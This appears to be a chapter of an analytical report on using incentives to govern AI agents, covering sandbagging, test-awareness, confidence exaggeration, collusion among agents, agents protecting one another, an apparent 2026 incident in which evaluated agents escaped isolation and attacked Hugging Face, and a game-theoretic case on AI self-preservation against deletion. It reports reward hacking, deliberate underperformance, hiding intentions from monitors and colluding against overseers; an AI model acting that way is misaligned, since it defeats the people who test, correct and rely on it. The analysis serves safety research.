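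*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options at ten time horizons. Changing the options' labels from a and b to x and y should make no difference. At some horizons it almost never did, but at others several families of models became less stable, and the order of the options also affected their choices. When the study put the same choice into eight scenarios, some models' preference for the long-term option shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others' barely changed.

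Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and say that readers can take their results as holding for a given prompt. That is reasonable in theory but awkward for a designer in practice, because a fine of 50 might be enough when an agent acts for a household but too small when the same agent acts for a company.

The evidence on whether models respond to how much they stand to gain or lose is scarcer and less encouraging. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applied ideas from criminology to AI models that could cheat on a task. Among the three models that cheated, repeated failure and criticism raised the rate of cheating from 68 to 86 per cent, but under a threat of shutdown it was 67 per cent. A model that weighed its losses should have reacted more to the threat of shutdown than to criticism, which takes nothing away from it.

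The researchers also tested a "guardian cue". In criminology, a guardian is someone whose presence discourages an offence. The cue reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97 to 75 per cent of episodes. It made no clear difference for the DeepSeek model (67 and 63 per cent) or the Qwen model (68 and 70 per cent). The researchers designed most of these comparisons after seeing their main results and did not correct for the number of tests, so the figures are suggestive at best.

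*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports a similar finding. The researchers needed models that gave in to serious threats but ignored pointless ones. In preliminary experiments, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to serious ones. The researchers suggest that training text contains very few pointless threats, so a model may have learned that people usually give in when threatened. Such a model might obey a rule just because the rule mentions a penalty. The designer could then deter it easily, but could not rely on the theory to set the size of the penalty, and a rival could manipulate the model with an empty threat.

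### Rewards that work through training

Rewards in training can shape an agent's behaviour whether or not it wants anything, which is why debate and peer scoring could change how models behaved in experiments. This is the best answer to Kolt's objection. But training reinforces whatever behaviour is rewarded, which may not be what the designer intended.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must report its confidence before it acts. If its confidence is above a threshold, it may act without asking anyone. The designer rewards the agent both for accurate confidence and for completing tasks, and it can complete a task only if it gets approval.

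Suppose a coding agent has a 70 per cent chance of repairing a program correctly but may go ahead only if it reports at least 80 per cent confidence. Under the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, an agent that reports a confidence of r when the true chance is p loses (r − p)² on average compared with reporting p. Reporting 80 per cent therefore loses 0.01. If going ahead is worth 1 to the agent, it gains by exaggerating unless the designer multiplies the Brier penalty by at least 100. If its true chance is 79 per cent, the multiplier must be at least 10,000.

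Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can fully achieve good actions, honest confidence and freedom from approval all at once when some tasks are beyond its reliable ability. Small exaggerations are also hard to catch, because halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. The result applies even to agents that don't plan ahead. For one broad class of agents, they prove that gradient-based training moves the agent away from honest reports even if it starts out reporting honestly.

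They also ran an experiment with 540 configurations, in which a model produced several answers to each task and they used the scoring rule to pick the best. All five of their predictions held, including for two more families of open-weight models. Because the scoring rule determined the choice, the experiment shows which answers such rewards select, but not that a model would exaggerate on purpose. Their two proposed remedies, commitment and separating roles, preserve good actions and honest confidence but reduce the agent's autonomy.

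### From training to use

An agent does not necessarily pursue the reward that shaped it in training. Suppose a developer trains an AI heating adviser on ratings from homeowners. The trained adviser might aim to lower heating bills, get high ratings, or reassure homeowners. If all three goals led to the same advice in every training conversation, they would have earned the same rewards, so training could not have favoured one over another.

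The goals lead to different behaviour once people use the adviser in new situations. An adviser whose goal is to reassure homeowners, for example, might hide a serious boiler fault. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Withholding ratings would affect only an adviser that pursues ratings, so no change to the rating system would give the reassuring adviser an incentive to stop. To choose an effective incentive, the designer needs to know at least roughly which goal the agent learned.

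Tests before release pose a further difficulty because many models can tell when they are being tested. Bergemann and colleagues cite Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. They also cite Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. According to these reports, Claude Opus 5 can tell tests from real use when asked, though in more realistic tests it rarely mentions believing that it is being tested.

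A penalty is a much weaker deterrent if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose one interaction in five is a test, a violation is worth 100 to the agent, and only violations in tests lead to a sanction. If the agent can't recognise tests, a sanction of 500 is just enough to deter it. Now suppose it recognises nine tests in ten, behaves well in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Out of 100 interactions, it would be tempted to commit a violation in 80 real cases and 2 unrecognised tests. The chance of a sanction for each violation falls to 2 in 82, so the sanction has to rise to 4,100. If the agent recognised every test, no sanction would be large enough.

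This can happen even if an agent doesn't reason about tests. If developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the models that remain will include those that misbehave only where nobody looks. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

The obvious remedy is to apply penalties in real use as well. Bergemann and colleagues also suggest that designers could control what an agent can learn about whether it is being tested. An agent that can never be sure has to treat every real case as a possible test. This requires tests realistic enough to fool the agent, and building them is likely to get harder as agents improve.

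### When an agent can hide its ability

An agent can also fail tests on purpose if it expects the results to affect what it is allowed to do later. Researchers call this sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues analyse when a designer can still learn something useful from the tests. As in their example of a monitor, the human wants the agent's action to equal a state θ between 0 and 1, and the agent wants it to be θ + b. Here, though, an agent of ability c can't take any action above c. The designer sees the test result and sets a cap on the agent's actions, such as a spending limit.

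If the designer knew the agent's bias, the best cap would be 1 − b, or c if that is lower. With a bias of 0.4, for example, the cap is 0.6. In the states where the cap restrains the agent, its action is too high in the lower ones and too low in the higher ones, by up to 0.4 in each direction. Raising or lowering the cap would increase one kind of error by more than it reduced the other.

Suppose there are only two possible models, a weak one with ability 0.8 and a strong one with ability 1, and they are equally likely. The table gives the best caps when the strong model is more biased than the weak one and when it is less biased.

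| | Bias | Best cap if the designer knew the bias | Best cap when the model can sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model more biased: weak model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Strong model more biased: strong model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| Strong model less biased: weak model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Strong model less biased: strong model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the strong model is more biased, the designer wants to give it the tighter cap. But the strong model could then fail the test and get the looser cap meant for the weak one. The designer's best option is therefore a single cap of about 0.71 for both, which makes the test useless. The cap still reduces the human's average squared error from 0.064 to 0.047, close to the 0.042 she would get if she knew each model's bias.

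When the strong model is less biased, the designer can use the ideal caps. The strong model has no reason to fail the test, because that would lower its cap from 0.9 to 0.6. The weak model would benefit from the higher cap but can't pass. Evaluation therefore screens out the misaligned model without measuring its alignment. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If the most biased models are those of middling ability, the designer can give some of them the same cap and still give the most capable models a higher one.

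Leading AI companies' safety policies tie the release of a model to its measured capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, holds back a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A higher score can therefore bring tighter limits, which gives a capable model that wants to avoid them a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Bergemann and colleagues cite two 2024 reports, one by Meinke and colleagues and one by OpenAI, of models that did this when told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of their knowledge.

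The designer in this model already knows how bias varies with ability. Nobody knows this for real systems, and Bergemann and colleagues treat rising and falling bias only as possibilities. If AI systems become better aligned as they become more capable, incentives can help a great deal, but largely because training has already solved the hardest part of the problem. If they become worse aligned, a designer must instead rely on limits that apply to every system.

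### Alignment and interpretability

Interpretability research tries to find out how a model works and what it will do. Bergemann and colleagues ask whether a designer should prefer a training method that makes models less biased on average or one that makes their bias easier to predict. They call an agent more interpretable when the designer's beliefs about its bias are less spread out. Every model in this version has full ability, so any model can imitate any other, and a single cap is again the best the designer can do as long as no possible bias exceeds the cap. If the average bias is m and its variance is s², the best cap is

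1 − √(m² + s²).

Better alignment and better understanding of an agent's bias therefore each justify a looser cap, and one can substitute for the other. A designer who is certain that the bias is 0.3 should set the cap at 0.7. A designer who thinks the bias is equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.42 should choose the same cap, because the uncertainty offsets the lower average bias of 0.24.

Alignment and predictability are each worth more when the designer has more of the other. Suppose the agent's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, for an average of 0.1. A more predictable training method that produced a bias of exactly 0.1 would reduce the human's loss from 0.0154 to 0.0087, an improvement of 0.0068 before rounding. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, a method that produced exactly 0.3 would reduce the loss by only 0.0009. The better-aligned agent has a looser cap, so the loss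 depends more on what it chooses to do. The tighter cap on the more biased agent already limits the worst cases.

This result depends on whether "interpretability" means producing models with a predictable bias or finding out the bias of a particular model. A tool that measured a model's bias perfectly would let the designer set a separate cap for each model.

| Possible biases | One cap | Bias always at the average | Designer reads each model's bias |
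|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.2 | 0.0154 | 0.0087 | 0.0147 |
| 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.0549 | 0.0540 | 0.0520 |

In this example, reading the bias is worth nearly four times as much for the worse-aligned models as for the better-aligned ones (0.0029 compared with 0.0008). Predictable training and good alignment may well raise each other's value, as Bergemann and colleagues argue, but a tool that exposes a particular model's goals could be most useful when alignment is poor. Either way, a designer who uses incentives still gains from knowing more about each agent's goals.

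### Control and cooperation

So far in this section, each agent has served one designer. When many people send their own agents to deal with one another, things can go wrong even if every agent does exactly what its user wants. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood study this problem in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). In their delegation games, each user has one agent and only the agents act.

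In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on the motorway gets 6, and a car alone on the beach road gets 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces this to 3 each on the motorway or 0 each on the beach road. Suppose the passengers have exactly the same preferences as their cars. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they tossed a coin to decide which car took the beach road, each would get 4 on average.

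Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of cooperation. A failure of control is one in which an agent doesn't serve its own user, as when a car takes the motorway although its passenger wanted to see the sea. They divide each kind of failure into a problem of alignment and a problem of capability, and define a measure for each:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How similar an agent's preferences are to its user's | How much of the utility available to it an agent obtains, given what the others do |
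| Cooperation | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another | How far the agents improve on their worst equilibrium |

The four measures are independent, so a designer can't infer one from another. Cooperation can also fail almost completely under perfect control. Suppose two agents can each share or grab. If both share, each gets 99, and if both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by grabbing, whatever the other does, so both grab and get 1 instead of 99.

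Agents with perfect scores for control and for their ability to cooperate may still favour some users too heavily. Suppose an installer has one free day before winter. It is worth 10 to one homeowner and 6 to another, but the second homeowner's agent records all her utilities as three times their real size. This changes none of the agent's own choices, so by the measure above it is perfectly aligned. But if the two agents cooperate by maximising their combined total, they will compare 10 with 18 and give the day to the second homeowner, who values it less. In general, such agents still reach an outcome that nobody could improve for one user without hurting another.

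Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem puts an upper limit on how much the users lose compared with the best outcome they could have had together. One part of the limit grows with each agent's misalignment from its user. Another grows with the agents' mistakes and their failure to cooperate, and a remainder covers unequal weights like those in the installer example. If every part is zero, the users get the best outcome. If any part is large, they might still get a good outcome by luck, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving only some of these problems is not enough.

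They checked this on randomly generated games. In the simplest test, they held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The users' average welfare rose with each measure. In small games, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy when there are only about ten possible outcomes. The limit was looser in larger games. None of the agents were language models, and calculating the measures for real systems would require data on the preferences of both users and agents.

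The theorem is consistent with Collina and colleagues' result that a user can do well with several misaligned advisers. In their market, one user chooses among advisers whose biases cancel out, and she makes the final decision herself. In a delegation game, the agents act, and a bias in one user's agent doesn't correct a bias in another's. Sourbut and colleagues' limit also adds up the agents' misalignments, so it can't account for any that cancel.

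A designer of incentives can address both kinds of failure. A toll of 2 on the motorway, for example, would make a car choose the beach road whenever it expected the other to take the motorway. But the toll works only if the cars respond to it, and it doesn't help a passenger whose car has misunderstood where she wants to go. The ability to cooperate can also work against the designer, because two cars that can agree to take turns on the motorway have much the same skills as two heating advisers that agree not to expose each other.

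## Collusion between agents

Collusion is coordination between agents that defeats the purpose of the rules people placed them under. For example, the two heating advisers could agree to slant their reports and never expose each other. The main theorems about competing advisers, peer scoring and coupled rewards apply only to agents that deviate alone, so they do not cover collusion. Bergemann and colleagues require only that honest behaviour be *one* equilibrium of their rules, and leave rules that would deter collusion to future work.

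Something has to hold such a pact together, because either adviser gains in the short run by exposing the other. When agents meet repeatedly, the threat of losing the pact may be enough. Suppose both advisers return to honesty for good after the first betrayal. A betrayer then gets 4 points once and 0 afterwards, while an adviser that keeps the pact gets 3 every round. The discount factor, δ, is the value an agent puts on a point in the next round compared with a point now, allowing for the chance that there is no next round. Keeping the pact is worth 3/(1 − δ), so the pact holds if δ is at least 1/4. The general condition is

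δ ≥ (payoff from breaking the pact − payoff from keeping it) / (payoff from breaking the pact − payoff per round afterwards).

Advisers that meet every day could easily have a δ above 1/4. They also don't need to communicate to collude, as long as each can see what the other did last time.

### Drexler's case for large, varied groups

In 2022 Eric Drexler, who co-wrote the 1988 papers on software markets, challenged the common belief that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. He restated his argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He argues that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of individually untrustworthy systems if they arrange the group so that collusion fails. He recalls that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea.

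Drexler lists six conditions that affect how easily agents collude:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Few | Many |
| Defectors | The pact works without everyone | One defector ruins the pact |
| Similarity | Agents share histories and goals | Agents have different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | Any agent can reach any other | Information flows through a few chosen channels |
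| Decisions | Agents decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | Agents decide once and see little |
| Shared knowledge | All the agents know their situation | Agents lack common knowledge of it |

He thinks designers have ordinary reasons to choose conditions that make collusion harder, because several different systems will propose better answers than one and varied critics will catch more mistakes. In what he calls an agency architecture, some AI systems compete to propose plans and others compete to criticise them. People choose a plan, and specialised agents carry it out while other systems monitor the work.

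The heating advisers show why a larger pact could be harder to sustain. Suppose each agent in a pact has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, and one report ends it. Two agents have a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret, twenty have a 36 per cent chance, and a hundred have a 0.6 per cent chance. A defector also gains more from a larger group. An adviser that exposes nineteen others in one round gets 22 points, so that pact holds only if δ is at least 0.86, compared with 0.25 for two advisers.

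Limiting what the advisers can observe also makes collusion harder to sustain. If the designer announces exposures and points only every ten rounds, a betrayer can collect 4 points in each of those rounds before its partner finds out. A pact between two advisers then holds only if δ is at least 0.87.

The secrecy calculation assumes that the agents decide independently. Twenty copies of one model with the same instructions might all report the pact or all keep it secret. The chance of secrecy would then stay at 95 per cent however many copies there were. Drexler accepts that a designer must sometimes treat copies as a single source of information. He also notes that people can restart a copy from a saved state and test it many times, which makes some deceptions risky for the copy.

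His other conditions are harder to meet in commercial use. Many valuable agents work over the internet, where it is hard to restrict who they communicate with, and the most capable language models are trained on much the same text. Drexler replies that he claims only that *some* arrangements resist collusion, so finding one that doesn't fails to refute him. That is logically correct, but a developer can choose only among arrangements it can build and afford, and it needs evidence that the one it chooses resists collusion.

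In comments on the subject, Drexler accepts that models may exchange messages people can't interpret while they draft and test proposals, because ordinary language is too limited for much design work. He would rely on the finished plan being concrete and clearly explained, but agents could use those messages to agree on what to leave out of it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI risk, responded to Drexler's 2022 argument. If twenty systems far more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating, he thinks it is arrogant to assume that people can stop them. Each system would only need to predict the others well enough to cooperate with those that would cooperate in return, even if the systems had different goals. People couldn't join the deal, because they can't predict such systems well enough. If they could, Yudkowsky adds, they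 could make a deal with a single AI and wouldn't need several.

Prediction could hold a pact together even between agents that meet only once. Suppose the first heating adviser settles on a plan, and the second inspects it and reads it correctly with probability p. The second adviser keeps the pact if it expects the first to keep it, and otherwise reports honestly and checks. The first adviser has three options:

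| The first adviser's plan | Payoff if the second reads it correctly | Payoff if the second misreads it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pact | 3 | −2 |
| Slant its report and expose the other | −2 | 4 |
| Report honestly and expose the other | 0 | 1 |

Keeping the pact is the best plan once p, the probability that the second adviser reads the first correctly, exceeds 6/11, or about 55 per cent. The designer can make the pact harder to sustain by raising the fine for a slanted report to 10 and paying it to the adviser that exposes the slant. This raises the threshold for p to 87 per cent.

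The reward for exposure shouldn't be larger than the fine, though. If the fine stayed at 2 and the reward rose to 10, the advisers could both slant their reports on purpose and expose each other every time, for a net gain of 8 points each.

Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will be able to read one another's plans this well. It is probably easiest for copies, which can predict each other by working out what they would do themselves, and hardest for systems that have different designs and little contact with each other. Yudkowsky is describing systems far beyond human ability, for which 87 per cent might not be hard to reach.

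He grants that two agents with exactly opposite goals might have no reason to cooperate, but doubts that anyone could produce such a pair by training neural networks. In debate, one debater's reward is the other's loss, but the contest is zero-sum only if the debaters care about nothing except the reward. Suppose the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, but both would gain 5 if the judge approved a certain harmful plan. Each would do better by helping to get the plan approved, even if it lost the debate.

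Agents that want the same thing don't have completely opposed interests. If two agents each want sole control of a data centre, both would still rather toss a coin for it than have the operator shut them both down.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect a formal proof that collusion is inevitable, and he accepts that people might be able to keep relatively weak systems from cooperating. He asks what those systems could do to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answers that they could help design defences, plan strategy and run mock attacks, so that people are well protected before the stronger systems arrive. He adds that his argument about collusion doesn't assume the systems have limited intelligence.

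Yudkowsky also objects that AI systems built to catch one another's deceptions have to think about deception and other minds. He would rather build a system for a narrow engineering task and shut the project down if the system began to think about either. This is a real drawback of using AI systems as critics, because an agent that can recognise a misleading report has learned much of what it needs to write one.

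The most reasonable view seems to be a middle one, that Drexler is right about large groups designed to resist collusion and Yudkowsky is right about two unrestricted debaters, who become more likely to collude as they become more capable. With only two agents, each needs just one partner to cooperate, and a defector has just one rival to expose. But this view is little reassurance about ordinary markets, where nobody chooses the agents for their differences or controls how they communicate.

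### Merging instead of making deals

Pacts can fail because each agent has to worry about betrayal. AI systems might avoid that worry by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and act on incomplete information about each other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it is harder to make everyone in the larger company serve its goals. Dai suggested that two AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because they could create a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals.

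In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concluded that AIs won't need law among themselves if they can merge their goals. In that case, people can't count on sharing the law's protection, which was how Hanson hoped robots and people would keep the peace.

The second conclusion is about competition between AI systems. Some researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. A corrigible AI apparently couldn't merge with one that refuses correction, since the merged system would have to both accept and refuse correction. Dai worries that AIs that can't merge may lose out to those that can, even though being unable to merge might look like a safety advantage.

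Merging may well be hard. The two AIs would have to agree on how much weight each one's goals receive, and each would gain by exaggerating what it could get without a deal. Each would also have to verify that the other had handed over its resources. Reading each other's code might help with verification, but people can't currently read a neural network's goals from its code.

Current systems can't merge in Dai's sense, and the ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually. That would give people a chance to notice the trend, but it could still end with many AIs acting as one.

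### What a pact would do to each scheme

The papers that propose these schemes don't calculate what collusion would cost, but their worked examples supply the numbers needed to do so.

In the peer-scoring example with types H and L, honest agents score 2/3 on average. If both report H whatever their true types, they each score 7/9. The designer then always believes that the state is 1 and recommends action 1. This is right only half the time, so the human's average payoff falls from 1 to 0.5.

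An agent can break the pact by reporting L while the other reports H, which earns it a score of 1. If both are honest from then on, the pact holds only when δ is at least (1 − 7/9)/(1 − 2/3), or 2/3. Multiplying every score by 1,000 wouldn't change this threshold, because the gains from keeping and breaking the pact would grow by the same factor. Hiding the scores wouldn't conceal a broken pact, because the designer recommends action 0 as soon as one agent reports L, and the other agent can work out why.

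A better defence in this case is for the designer to track how often each pair of reports occurs. Honest agents would both report H in half of all rounds, so they would do it ten times in a row in only one of every 1,024 ten-round sequences. Colluding agents could hide their pact by matching the honest frequencies, but their average score would then fall back to 2/3 and they would gain nothing. This defence works only if the designer knows how common each pair of types is and those proportions stay constant.

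**Coupled rewards.** In the house with two heating agents, whose biases are 0.4 and −0.1, the designer fines both for any gap between their temperatures, and fines agent 1 more heavily. If the agents maximise their combined payoff instead of acting separately, the homeowner's loss rises about ninefold:

| | Acting separately | Maximising their combined payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's temperature | θ + 0.05 | θ + 0.178 |
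| Agent 2's temperature | θ − 0.05 | θ + 0.122 |
| Agent 1's payoff | −0.1575 | −0.0602 |
| Agent 2's payoff | −0.0075 | −0.0509 |
| Homeowner's loss | 0.005 | 0.047 |

By adding their payoffs together, the agents cancel the effect of the unequal fines and settle near the average of their biases, 0.15.

Agent 2 does worse under this pact, so agent 1 would have to compensate it by at least 0.043. Agent 1 gains 0.097, so it could do this and still come out ahead. If the designer could prevent all such compensation, collusion would help the homeowner, because any pact that both agents preferred to acting separately would move both temperatures closer to θ. Preventing it is difficult in practice, because agents that meet in many houses can compensate each other by giving way in one house in return for a concession in another.

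If the agents' biases are equal and opposite, even a pact to maximize their combined payoff does not harm the homeowner. With biases of 0.4 and −0.4, and fines designed for that case, the pact would reduce the homeowner's loss from 0.0128 to 0.004.

The distinction between equal and unequal biases also matters for Collina and colleagues' theorem on competing advisers. Their weighted alignment condition allows any non-negative weights on the advisers' utilities, but a coalition that can share its gains will maximise the unweighted sum. The user can therefore be sure that such a coalition will serve her only if her own utility matches the unweighted average of the advisers' utilities, apart from a constant.

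In the original drug example, both companies' bonuses are 0.5, so the plain average matches the doctor's utility and the companies would gain nothing by agreeing to keep her uninformed. Their combined utility is 1.5 if she prescribes correctly and 1.1 if she prescribes drug A to everyone.

Now suppose company A's bonus is 1.5 and company B's is still 0.5. Weights of 1/4 and 3/4 cancel the biases exactly, so the theorem guarantees the doctor a utility of 0.5 as long as the companies compete. The companies' combined utility would be 2. If both advisers told her nothing useful and she prescribed drug A to everyone, company A would get 1.8 and company B 0.3, for a total of 2.1. Company A could pay company B 0.5 to go along with this, which would leave both companies better off but reduce the doctor's utility to 0.3.

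Bergemann and colleagues keep a biased monitor honest with a scheme that tempts the actor to take extreme actions whenever the monitor misreports the actor's bias. An actor that promised to ignore the temptation would defeat the scheme. In their example, the actor's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1. The monitor could report the actor's bias as 0.2, which would cut the actor's fine from 0.6 to 0.4 per unit, and in return the actor would never take the extreme action. The monitor's average loss would fall from 0.01 to about 0.0003, and the human's would rise from 0 to about 0.009.

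The general condition for repeated play shows how patient the agents have to be in four of these examples:

| Pact | Payoff from keeping it | Payoff from breaking it | Payoff per round afterwards | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heating advisers never expose each other | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two firms divide a market for two products | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,444 | 0.36 |
| Two personalised advisers keep their users uninformed | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
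| Two agents always report H under peer scoring | 7/9 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

None of these values is high for agents that expect to deal with each other many times. Agents that remember nothing between tasks and don't care about later ones would have a δ of zero. Drexler prefers decisions without a history for this reason, but users often want assistants with long memories.

### Language models that raise prices

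Pricing experiments provide the clearest evidence that AI systems can collude without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a 2020 economics study by Calvano and colleagues in which programs simpler than LLMs competed repeatedly on price. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward from each action by trial and error, and they learned to charge more than the competitive price.

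Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in markets with a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. They behaved similarly in auctions.

Fish and colleagues found that varying seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions substantially changed the models' prices. They also found that concern about price wars helped keep prices high. This resembles the threat that sustains the heating advisers' pact, since a seller has a reason not to cut its price if it expects the cut to start a price war.

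The effect of wording is a problem for regulators because a company could accidentally set off collusion with an ordinary instruction about profit, and an inspector who read the instruction might see nothing wrong. Wording might also offer a remedy, if some instructions reliably kept prices low. But in the later Cournot experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, even an explicit ban on collusion had little effect by itself.

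The same experiment roughly tests Drexler's point about variety, because it paired models both with copies of themselves and with models from other developers. With no rules, pairs of copies had an average collusion score of about 2.98 out of 4. The overall average was 3.10, which implies about 3.22 for mixed pairs, so models from different developers colluded at least as much as copies did.

The result counts against relying only on different developers to prevent collusion. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's proposal, which also gives agents opposed roles. Both firms in the experiment were sellers that gained from higher prices. A third agent that bought the products, or one rewarded for exposing market division, would have had different interests.

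These markets also made it unusually easy for agents to collude. Each firm had only a few numbers to choose, saw the results every round and had instructions to maximise profit. Two advisers that wanted to mislead a homeowner would face a harder task, because they would have to agree on a false account that was consistent in every detail. But the pricing results show that agents can collude without making an agreement, so a designer who only searches their messages for one may miss the collusion.

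### Agents that protect one another

A selfish agent colludes because it expects something in return, but an agent might also protect another because it gives some weight to the other's outcome. When one heating adviser exposes its rival's slanted report, it gains 1 point and the rival's payoff falls from 3 to −2. An adviser that values each of its rival's points more than a fifth as much as its own will therefore not expose the report.

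This kind of protection doesn't require repeated meetings, communication or trust, so several of Drexler's conditions would not prevent it. It seems most plausible among copies of one model. If the copies all pursue the same outcome in the world, each has as much reason to protect another copy as itself. A copy of a system may then be a poor choice to monitor it, even if the two never communicate.

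Higher rewards prevent only some collusion. If a fine of 10 goes to the adviser that exposes the slant, an adviser would keep quiet only if it valued each of its rival's points at more than 77 per cent of one of its own. That would deter collusion between mildly loyal advisers, but two copies with identical goals would still protect each other. A designer would do better to choose a monitor that gains nothing from the other agent's success.

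### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unauthorised coordination between AI agents happened in July 2026. During an OpenAI evaluation of agents' hacking ability, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

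About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring system worked.

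All of these agents belonged to OpenAI. They were not rivals, and OpenAI was not using them to check one another. The incident therefore doesn't show that competing companies' agents would collude, or that an agent rewarded for exposing the others would have stayed silent. In Drexler's terms, it combined several conditions that make collusion easy. The agents were working on the same evaluation, could communicate, and had days to build on one another's work.

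The incident is much stronger evidence about two of the safeguards on his list, one of which is restricted communication. OpenAI had put the agents in separate computing environments, but they still found a way to share information on a large scale. A designer can't assume that agents are isolated just because they were meant to be, particularly when they are skilled at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

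The other safeguard is the number of agents, but a large group makes collusion difficult only if a few defectors can stop it. About 500 agents didn't join the attack, and at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, but the attack went ahead without them. An agent can also refuse to join without telling a person. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report of August 2026.

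Many schemes for catching collusion depend on an accurate record of what each agent said and did, so the agents must not be able to alter it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

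## Whether people keep their place among competing AI systems

Incentives among competing AI systems could work as designed and still do little for people. Even if the two heating advisers respond to every reward and fine and never collude, they give honest advice only because the homeowner has money to spend and a court can make them pay fines. If people came to own a tiny share of the economy, AI-run businesses would have little reason to compete for them as customers. Courts might also struggle to collect fines from businesses richer than the governments that back the courts.

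### Protection from a balance of power

With several AI systems, one failure need not be a disaster. Suppose each system has a 5 per cent chance of turning against people. If one system controls everything, the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. Now suppose ten equally powerful systems share control, and it takes six of them to overpower the rest. The chance of disaster is then about 3 in a million if they fail independently, but still 5 per cent if they are copies with the same flaw.

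A balance of power also gives each system a reason to defend shared rules. A system with a tenth of the world's computing power can't take the rest by force, so it does better by trading, which requires secure property and reliable contracts. Hanson's hope that law would keep robots peaceful rests on similar reasoning, as do the proposals modelled on the US Constitution, which would extend civilisation's existing rules to AI systems instead of building one benevolent ruler.

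Rules that protect AI systems from each other don't necessarily protect people. Ten systems might respect one another's property because each can retaliate. If one of them seized a person's house, she could not retaliate, so she would depend on the other nine to object. They might object if the seizure made them think they could be next. But a rule against taking from other AI systems would protect them just as well as a rule against taking from anyone.

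### Rights that give AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a reason why AI systems would want people to stay around. Under present law an AI system is property, and its owner can delete or retrain it at will. A company would rather have a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80 per cent than by 40 per cent, so a misaligned system should expect replacement. Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game in which each side either attacks, meaning that it tries to disempower the other for good, or leaves the other alone:

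| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on the assumption that striking first gives a real advantage.

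Any scheme that relies on sanctions has trouble deterring an AI system that expects its owner to delete it anyway, because that system has nothing further to lose by breaking a rule. A fine of 500 deters a system only if it can expect to keep the 500 by obeying.

The obvious remedy is to promise not to delete the system. Suppose people keep making the system work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. Both sides prefer this arrangement, because the system would get only 1,000 from a war and people would get only 3,000 by leaving the system alone. But this peace is fragile, because if the two sides had only 3,999 to divide instead of 5,000, no division would give the system more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The system would also have reason to doubt the promise, because people would gain by breaking it.

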